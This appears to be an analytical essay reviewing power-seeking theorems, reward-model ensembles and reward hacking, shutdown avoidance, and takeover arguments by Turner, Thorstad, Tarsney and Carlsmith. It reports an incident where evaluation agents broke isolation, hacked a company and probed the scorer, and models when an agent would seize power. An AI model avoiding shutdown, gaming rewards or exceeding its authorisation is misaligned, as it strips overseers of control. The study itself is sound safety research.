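Ensembles are still the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026). Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, and recent results support this. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model was trained on school maths problems with the average score of four different language models as its reward. Its accuracy rose and then fell, while the average score kept rising.

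*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) divides each evaluator's error into a part that all the evaluators share and a part specific to that evaluator. Averaging J evaluators divides the variance of the individual parts by J but leaves the shared part unchanged. Disagreement between evaluators reveals only the individual parts.

The proof that scores alone can't reveal a shared error is short. Suppose a response's true quality is 5 and every evaluator gives it a 7. The scores would be the same if the true quality were 7 and no evaluator had made an error. To tell these cases apart, developers need evidence from outside the ensemble.

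The variance penalty has no effect on an error that all the ensemble members make equally. These errors also limit methods like the one in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), which assumes that measured uncertainty bounds the error in the reward.

Afrin and Shihab also compared six ways of combining or selecting among five evaluators to choose one of 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. Using the mean led to a correct answer 10% of the time, and using the worst-case rule did so 10.8% of the time. No rule was clearly better than the mean, but the model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

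Other researchers have measured how much language models' errors overlap when the models act as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express the overlap as an effective number of judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Their main panel had ten judges, from five open-weight models with two prompts each. The average correlation between judges was 0.21, so the panel provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a correlation of 0.56, equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. These three were far more accurate than the open-weight models, at 91–93%, but their mistakes tended to coincide. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a different panel of nine was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51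 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent.

The cause is unclear. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models. In Hossain and colleagues' main dataset, leading models from different companies overlapped about as much as three models from Google did, so choosing judges from several companies may not be enough. Combining six leading models with five weaker ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8.

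### Independent draws or variations on one function

These measurements suggest that the members of an ensemble are more like variations on one learned function than independent draws. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) provides more evidence for this. One reward model with three output layers did about as well as an ensemble of three complete models, even though its outputs shared almost all of their parameters.

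The members do vary, but some of the variation is systematic. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on two families of language models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. They compared two models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, by having them rate one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based model preferred "Freedom".

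Across the ten models, those based on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and those based on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. An ensemble built on one family would share that family's preference. (Liking the word "success" is no evidence that a reward model would favour acquiring resources.)

Averaging many independent reward functions lets even a small penalty deter survival, as shown earlier, but this result changes when the functions are similar. Suppose the rewards are again uniform between 0 and 1, but the rewards any two functions give to the same outcome have correlation ρ. The mean of 100 functions then has the same variance as the mean of 100/(1 + 99ρ) independent ones. The table's values are derived from this formula, with a normal approximation for the correlated rows. The two correlations come from Hossain and colleagues.

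| Reward functions averaged | Equivalent independent functions | Average gain from the hub | Survival best, cost of 0.1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, independent | 100 | 0.016 | 1.3% |
| 100, correlation 0.21 | 4.6 | 0.076 | 44% |
| 100, correlation 0.56 | 1.8 | 0.12 | 53% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.167 | 57% |

If survival carries no penalty, it is optimal two-thirds of the time in every row. When it does carry a penalty, averaging correlated reward functions reduces how often survival is optimal much less than averaging independent ones does. Adding more functions makes little difference, since at a correlation of 0.21 even an unlimited number is equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

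The table is only an illustration, because Hossain and colleagues measured errors in judging text, not rewards for outcomes such as shutdown. Reward models also agree about many things they get right, so their scores could be more strongly correlated than their errors.

The table also treats the shared part of the rewards as a random draw, but training determines it. If the shared part favours shutdown or survival, averaging makes it more dominant, as with the shared bonus. Counting permutations can't show which of the two it favours, so developers would have to test the reward models on outcomes that involve shutdown and survival.

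### Reward as a training signal

Even a perfect reward function might not become the goal of a policy trained on it. Turner made this objection in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which is summarised in a footnote in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Reward determines how training adjusts the network. It reinforces some behaviour and affects how the network acts in new situations, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will try to get reward there. For example, the CoinRun agent ignored the coin it had been rewarded for reaching and ran to the end of the level.

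Turner thinks this objection weakens the 2021 theorems more than the 2022 ones. The 2021 theorems are about optimal policies, which he now considers a misleading way to think about alignment. The 2022 theorems require only retargetability, and the decision procedure can be the whole training process, which takes a reward function and produces a policy that avoids shutdown with some probability. If permuting the rewards before training changes that probability in the way the theorems require, the counting argument holds regardless of the network's goals.

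Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training on different rewards would give a capable agent different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities. This is plausible, but the theorem specifically requires that whenever training on one reward function favours shutdown, training on its permuted partner favours survival.

The starting model can prevent this. Christian and colleagues give the formula for the policy that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty approximates. Each response has a probability proportional to

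(probability under the starting model) × exp(β × reward)

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. Permuting the rewards leaves the starting model's probabilities where they were.

For example, a policy might choose directly between off, x and y, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 assigned in some order. The table shows the chance of shutdown, by direct calculation. Each column covers two of the six ways to assign the rewards.

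| Starting probabilities of off, x and y | β | Off has 2 | Off has 1 | Off has 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 each | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 1 | 94% | 72% | 44% |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 5 | 99.9% | 5% | under 0.1% |

If the starting model has no preference, survival is more likely than shutdown in four of the six arrangements. If the starting model usually shuts down, a strong penalty reverses this, but when the penalty is weak, the reward outweighs it and survival is again more likely in four of the six. If the starting model usually survives, survival would be more common than the theorem requires.

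A language model learns its starting habits from a huge amount of text, and those habits could favour either seeking power or not seeking it. The theorem is therefore a better guide to agents trained with a lot of effective reinforcement learning than to agents that stay close to their starting model.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli also expect the tendency to grow as training becomes more effective. They illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player avoids traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets in a temple with many rooms. The game is difficult for reinforcement learning because rewards are rare.

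One question is whether an agent trained on a video game leaves the first room. In the simplest version, a reward function gives a separate number to every possible screen, and the agent receives only the reward for the screen it sees at step 1,000. Far more screens are possible if the agent has left the room, since it could be in more places with more combinations of items and points. An agent that could always reach the screen with the highest reward would therefore leave under the great majority of permutations of the rewards across screens.

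Real learning algorithms can't search every possible sequence of moves. Turner and Tadepalli next consider a reward that depends only on the items the agent holds at the end, with one coefficient for each of the four kinds. What happens depends on how well the algorithm explores:

- DQN, an algorithm from 2015, never learns to leave the first room under any choice of coefficients. Permuting them can't make it leave, so it shows no tendency to do so.
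- A better algorithm might explore three more rooms and learn to fetch a sword. If it stays in the first room because a key is worth more than a sword, swapping the two coefficients makes it leave.
- Go-Explore, a later algorithm designed for exploration, can probably find many more combinations of items, so there are more ways to redirect it.

In the second case, Turner and Tadepalli assume that every item has a positive value and that the agent could finish with both the key and the sword. Both together are worth more than the key alone, so an optimal agent would leave with or without the swap. The swap makes a difference only for a suboptimal agent.

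This argument is about what different algorithms could learn, and Turner and Tadepalli call their analysis semi-formal. It still clearly predicts that an agent that can't find a way to avoid shutdown won't learn to do so under any reward function. This inability can hide a tendency to avoid shutdown that appears once the agent becomes more capable. In 2022, they wrote that existing agents weren't dangerous, since those agents couldn't learn such complicated sequences of actions.

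The prediction also depends on whether training can redirect only an agent's actions or also the outcomes they bring about. The paper shows that a simple learner which tries five opening moves and keeps the best one tends to avoid any particular move, because there are four alternatives. If only one move led to survival, the learner would therefore tend to die. For this reason, Turner and Tadepalli find it less worrying when training can redirect only the agent's actions.

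### Tests on language-model agents

In their experiments on same-length training, Cullen and colleagues also measured shutdown avoidance in language models. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models usually gave up part of their score to make shutdown more likely to come later. The questions included the scores, and this trade raised the expected score, so a model that had learned to maximise the score would make it even with no interest in survival. The models' choices therefore need not reflect a strong drive to keep running.

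Swapping the scores would help distinguish these explanations. In the earlier example question, the late shutdown had the higher score. With the scores swapped, paying would lower the expected score from 6.9 to 2.5. A model that maximises its score would stop paying, while a model disposed to keep running might still pay.

Even this wouldn't test the theorems, because with one early and one late outcome, the outcomes that require survival don't outnumber the others. A direct test would need several outcomes that require the agent to keep running and only one that follows shutdown. Researchers would train a separate copy of the agent on each permutation of the rewards and count how many copies avoid shutdown. For agents with many reward functions, they would apply each permutation to the whole set of functions and repeat the count for each aggregation rule. Cullen and colleagues addressed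 a different question by comparing two training methods.

Incidents outside such experiments are even harder to interpret. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated one in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Unauthorised access gives an agent more options, and the incident suggests that agents' lack of ability no longer protects people as it did in 2022. But METR concluded that the agents seemed to be acting mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, which is closer to reward hacking than to a general pursuit of power. The agents also communicated,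 so they aren't hundreds of independent cases. The incident is strong evidence that agents can take dangerous actions nobody authorised, but it can't show how they would have behaved under most permutations of their rewards.

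## How much do theorems about most reward functions tell us about actual agents?

An agent that breaks into a company's servers has gained some power, but far less than it would need to take control from humanity as a whole. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, asks whether the theorems support the larger fear, and concludes that they don't. He separates three claims that people often run together:

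- power would help to achieve a wide range of goals;
- a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power;
- they would be likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

In his definition of instrumental convergence, Bostrom infers that agents are likely to pursue certain things from the claim that those things are useful for many goals. Thorstad objects that agents have several goals and may not sacrifice the rest for one. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. And most people who want more money don't want to rule the world.

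The theorems partly close the gap between power being useful to an agent and the agent pursuing it. In Turner and colleagues' model, a reward function covers everything the agent cares about, including any scruples. If seizing power is strictly best under that function, an optimal agent seizes it. Someone who declines to rob a bank isn't a counterexample, since robbing it isn't best by that person's own values. It remains open whether an actual agent would have values that similarly weigh against seizing power, and how much power it would want if it didn't.

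### What avoiding shutdown leaves out

One of Thorstad's three objections to the theorems is that they support the wrong premise. A tendency to avoid shutdown would explain why people couldn't turn off an agent that was already pursuing something catastrophic, but not why the agent was pursuing it in the first place. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they don't prove it.

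Thorstad considers two ways to fill this gap. The first is that an agent might take resources from people to keep its own options open. But Gallow has argued that disempowering people could also remove options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. The second is that the theorems are already about power. But POWER is only the ability to achieve goals, and an agent could want that ability to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea.

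One agent's power also doesn't always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like the same toppings, but they would all go along with any other suggestion. Each could get any pizza on the menu, so each has absolute power over the outcome. One person's power limits another's only when they want different things and won't defer to each other.

This objection succeeds against anyone who cites the theorems as proof of a coming catastrophe. But an agent that avoids shutdown would be a problem even without a catastrophe, because people also need to be able to stop agents that make ordinary mistakes.

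### Dreamland

Thorstad also objects that designers could easily remove the threat by replacing the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it.

In the three-outcome world, suppose Dreamland has eight states where the agent can settle, and the rewards of x, y and these eight states are independent draws from one continuous distribution. The best of the ten states is in Dreamland 80% of the time, whereas the single off state was best only a third of the time.

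If defenders of the theorems accept this result, designers have an easy remedy. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the dream states are much alike and value them alike, they give up the assumption that every state can have its own reward. Without that assumption, counting states doesn't show that agents avoid ordinary shutdown either.

The second answer is more plausible, and it is less damaging than Thorstad suggests. If all the dream states must share one reward, Dreamland counts as a single option and is best a third of the time, like the off state it replaced. Survival is still best two-thirds of the time, as long as x and y differ in ways the agent cares about. The dilemma therefore shows that we have to count outcomes an agent would distinguish, and the theorems don't determine which those are.

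### Values the agent could have had

The remaining objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on permutations of them. Thorstad describes an agent that chooses between shutdown, a room on the left and a room on the right. It values shutdown at 3, two states in the left room at 2 each, two in the right room at 1 each, and everything else at 0, so it shuts down. Swapping the values of shutdown and one state on the right would send it to the right instead. If the agent maximises average reward, shutdown is strictly best under only about 19% of the permutations, by direct count.

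The permutations might still describe agents that the designers could easily have built instead, in which case an agent that accepts shutdown would be lucky to have its values. Thorstad doubts that luck plays much part. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values gives a person who would rather rob her, but few people came close to turning out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the options reduces the share of permutations that favour helping from a half to a quarter, but it doesn't make the person more dangerous.

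In an earlier version of the paper, Thorstad also considers an agent that is unsure of its own reward function. Thorstad points out that this uncertainty is already part of the distribution the agent uses to choose, and that permuting the distribution gives it no further reason to do anything. Thorstad also objects that the agents in these models are clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't.

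These points show that a count of permutations can't be read as a forecast, but they don't show that designers will get the values right. That depends on how closely a trained agent's values resemble a decent person's. Thorstad offers some evidence that designers might succeed. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model can recognise a harm when asked about it and still give it little weight when acting.

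### Goals that weigh against harming people

The bank example suggests that having several goals might restrain an agent. Whether it does depends on what the additional goals reward. Suppose the agent can reach x and y only by overpowering people. A reward function for its task assigns (5, 10, 0) to off, x and y, and one that penalizes only harm assigns (0, −100, −100). Their sum is (5, −90, −100), so the agent accepts shutdown.

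The usual count is unaffected, with the agent accepting shutdown in two of the six joint permutations of these two functions and avoiding it in four. But in those four, the harm function penalises accepting shutdown and leaves one way of overpowering people unpenalised. No designer who wanted to protect people would write such a function. If the two penalties must stay on x and y, the only remaining change is swapping x and y, and the agent accepts shutdown either way.

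A symmetric rule for combining goals therefore preserves the tendency to seek power, as the theorem requires. Including a goal that reliably penalises harm removes most of the permutations. Adding more goals doesn't reduce this tendency unless they also penalise harm.

The penalty also has to be large enough. Suppose the agent gives its task a weight of 90% and the harm function a weight of 10%. Overpowering people raises the task's reward by 5, which adds 4.5 to the weighted average, so the penalty must exceed 45 to deter the agent. If it raised the task's reward by 500, the penalty would have to exceed 4,500. Under the worst-case rule, any penalty is enough in this example, because off is worth at least 0 under both functions.

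Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares proved a general result of this kind in 2015, which Thorstad examines. Their agent divides resources among regions of the universe and adds up its utility over all of them. Suppose the best and worst states of one region differ by at most c in utility. If the agent can take resources from that region without a net loss of resources, and can use them to gain more than c elsewhere, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. An agent may therefore take resources from the region where people live even if it cares what happens there.

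Thorstad replies that designers choose how much weight the agent gives the human region, and if they give it the most, the agent moves resources into it instead. They could also cap the agent's utility, make the agent risk-averse, or have it ignore any act that people would probably judge catastrophic.

Those measures might work, but a high weight alone doesn't leave people in charge. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's toy universe, each region contains bits, and the agent values a region by how many of its bits are set to 1. If the agent gives the human region a large weight, it sets many of the bits there to 1 and burns the others for energy, whatever the people there wanted. *The Veto Variable* similarly argues that caring about people's welfare need not protect their power to overrule the agent. To protect that power, a goal that weighs against harm would have to count losing it as a harm.

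### Tarsney's decision trees

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that power is useful for most goals. He wants to state it without assuming that agents collect rewards over time, so he works with finite decision trees. Some branches of a tree depend on the agent's choices and others on chance, and every path ends in one of at least three possible outcomes. A complete plan is therefore a lottery over the outcomes. The agent's power at a position in the tree depends on the set of lotteries it can still bring about from there.

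The agent maximises the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each outcome. To represent complete ignorance of its goals, Tarsney draws this function from a distribution that meets three conditions:

- every permutation of a utility function is as likely as the original;
- every region of the space of utility functions has some probability, so the distribution excludes no broad type of goal;
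- the agent is indifferent between all outcomes with probability zero.

He doesn't assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent or that they follow a particular curve.

A type of power can then be weakly, strictly, or absolutely convergent. When an agent chooses between two positions, that type of power is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the position with more of it as the other position, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to do so, and absolutely convergent if the agent does so with probability 1. Each definition must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions. Tarsney tests four ways in which one position can offer more power than another.

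| What the more powerful position offers | Convergence |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and at least one more | strict |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room to change each one slightly in any direction | absolute |
| The first of these, but only after permuting the outcomes | weak |
| The second of these, but only after permuting the outcomes | strict |

The proof for extra lotteries is short. An agent with more lotteries to choose from can't do worse, and for each useful extra lottery, some utility function makes it strictly the best. The lottery stays strictly the best if the utilities change slightly, so under the condition that no type of goal is excluded, such utility functions have positive probability.

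Every agent that prefers some outcomes to others benefits from being able to shift probability toward whichever outcome it likes best. For example, suppose one position offers only an equal chance of three outcomes, while another lets the agent adjust those chances by moving up to ten percentage points from any outcome to any other. Whatever its preferences, the agent can do better in the second position by moving ten points from its least favourite outcome to its favourite.

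An example of Tarsney's shows how allowing permutations weakens the result. Going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 the probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery from going up into the first of these, so going down offers more power in the permuted sense. But the agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it prefers 2 to 1, and the two preferences are equally likely. The extra lottery doesn't make going down more likely, because agents that prefer outcome 1 would still rather go up.

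In the three-outcome world, the hub offers x, y and any mixture of them, and swapping the outcomes off and x turns shutdown into one of these options. The general result therefore guarantees only that survival is at least as likely as shutdown. It can't guarantee more because every choice at the hub gives the off outcome zero probability, so the hub's options don't vary in every direction. A direct count puts the probability of survival at two-thirds when no rewards are tied.

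Tarsney also applies his results to survival in general. An agent that stays alive could do nothing, and the world would then go roughly as it would have without the agent. Survival therefore leaves open every outcome that death does, and usually many more. He admits that this idealises the choice. Most real actions rule out some outcomes that other actions would leave open, so one real option seldom includes all the possibilities of another. Resisting shutdown, for instance, may rule out any outcome that depends on people continuing to trust the agent.

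### Why no measure ranks every choice

Tarsney proves that no numerical measure of how much power each position offers can predict what agents with unknown goals would choose. The proof uses the earlier example of a choice between ruling out one of four outcomes and raising the probability of one to 1/2.

An agent that values only one outcome prefers to promote it. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 prefers to rule out the fourth, because that is worth 1, while promoting a good outcome is worth only 5/6. A distribution can satisfy all three conditions and still put almost all its probability on either type of agent, so any ranking of the two positions will be wrong about nearly every agent under some permitted distribution.

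Turner and colleagues' POWER measure avoids this result only because it is defined relative to a distribution. Both types of agent in the example correspond to exchangeable distributions, and the two distributions give opposite POWER rankings of the two positions. So neither position has at least as much POWER as the other for "most" distributions in the technical sense.

### When power is almost absolute

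Tarsney finds the theory more useful for agents that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximises expected utility can't be in a better position than that. Almost absolute power is almost as attractive, because small changes in the probabilities of outcomes change expected utility only slightly.

How much an agent would risk for such power depends on what it would otherwise get. Suppose its favourite outcome is worth 1 and failure is worth 0. If it can expect 0.6 without seeking power, it will accept up to a 40% risk of failure, but if it can expect 0.98, it will accept at most 2%. Tarsney makes an exception for agents whose prospects are already very good or who would lose a lot by seeking power. He also expects weaker predictions in a world with many competing agents, where none could hope for near-absolute power and trying to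 gain more power would be very risky.

With many goals, an agent would probably do well without seeking more power. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* grants that many utility functions favour controlling almost everything, but not those that are easy to satisfy or concern only the near future. For example, if an agent's utility rises with its resources only up to ten units, an agent that already has ten gains nothing from having a thousand, so it will take no risk to get more.

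### Who has to show that a reward set is exceptional

Thorstad and Tarsney both distinguish a useful kind of power from the disempowerment of other people, and both hold that predicting catastrophe requires assumptions about what agents will ultimately want. Tarsney doesn't argue that real agents will have random goals, and he says it is unclear whether training will reliably remove unwanted tendencies.

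Thorstad and Tarsney differ on how much a general tendency tells us about actual agents. Thorstad thinks that agents with some capacity for moral learning are very different from random ones, so the number of harmful options hardly matters. Tarsney thinks the tendency may still predict behaviour when near-absolute power is within reach, and says that even a 50% chance of a power-seeking superintelligence would be more than enough to worry about. He also considers agents that dislike seeking power for its own sake. Such agents might refuse even absolute power, so convergence is no longer certain. But someone who knows nothing about an agent's preferences has no reason to think it is more likely to dislike power-seeking than to like it. Thorstad would answer that designers and users do know something about those preferences.

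The best defense of the theorems is that they shift the burden of proof. Since no list of reward values is safe in itself, anyone who calls a reward set safe has to show that the values are assigned to the right outcomes. Tarsney describes a similar argument, that developers would find it hard to be very confident before deployment that training has removed a default tendency.

Thorstad would put the burden of proof on those who make strong claims about catastrophe, since such claims need strong arguments. Gallow likewise asks which probability distribution over desires people have in mind when they think that an agent's desires would probably lead it to seek power.

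Which side is right depends on what the argument is for. Someone who forecasts that an agent will seek power has to defend probabilities that the theorems don't supply. But a developer who wants to release an agent needs to be confident that it is safe. Suppose the developer is 90% sure that the reward set is an exception that makes the agent accept shutdown, and otherwise considers all permutations equally likely. In the three-outcome world, the agent still avoids shutdown with a probability of about 7%. Ordinary evidence about training could easily justify the 90%, but it would take much more evidence to make the remaining risk negligible.

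A modest conclusion may be enough for some purposes. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their work on how humanity might survive powerful AI, accept that an agent can want power without wanting it enough to destroy anyone. States, for example, seek power but don't usually obliterate their rivals. They multiply the probabilities that AI systems will seek power and self-preservation, that people will treat those systems very badly, and that a catastrophe will follow if both happen, rather than relying on convergence alone. With made-up figures of 50%, 20% and 30%, the product is 3%. They need the argument only to lower the chance that alignment succeeds by a few percentage points.

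### What a prediction about one agent needs

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who defended the argument from power-seeking in earlier work, now says he left instrumental convergence too vague. He proposes comparing the agent's best plan that involves seeking power against people's wishes to its best plan that doesn't. The comparison depends on how likely the agent is to succeed, what it would gain, how bad failure would be, what it would have to do along the way, and how satisfied it would be with the alternative.

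These can go into a simple formula. Let p be the chance of success, S the value of success, F the value of failure, c the agent's reluctance to take the necessary steps, and N the value of the best alternative. Seeking power is then better for the agent when

pS + (1 − p)F − c > N

With S = 1, F = 0, N = 0.5 and c = 0, the agent needs more than a 50% chance of success. If its reluctance is worth 0.2, it needs more than 70%. A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* guesses that N would be close to zero for agents whose values have almost nothing in common with ours. In that case, even a small chance of success could be enough.

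The agent must also have a suitable plan available. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an agent has ten minutes to finish a coding task. Extra computing power might help, but the agent may not have time to hack into other machines and use them.

A forecast therefore needs three things that the theorems leave out: how probable each reward set is, which options the agent has, and how much it would gain from taking power. The table gives an invented example in which an observer is unsure which of three reward sets an agent has. Each value is what the agent would get, with its goals combined, if it did not seize power. On this scale, a successful seizure is worth 1 and a failed one is worth 0.

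| Reward set | Probability | Value of not seizing power | Seizes power if its chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalises harm heavily | 70% | more than 1 | never |
| Easy to satisfy | 20% | 0.95 | 95% |
| Ambitious | 10% | 0.3 | 30% |

If the agent has a 20% chance of success, the observer should expect it not to try. At 50%, the probability that it tries is 10%, and at 97% it is 30%, even though the agent's goals don't change.

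Carlsmith explains the classic arguments for AI takeover in a similar way. In these arguments, a superintelligence can usually take over very easily and by many routes, so it has little reason to worry about failing, and even a slight advantage over the alternative is enough to make takeover worthwhile. The 70% in the first row would also be less reassuring, because an agent with many routes to power might find one that its penalties don't cover.
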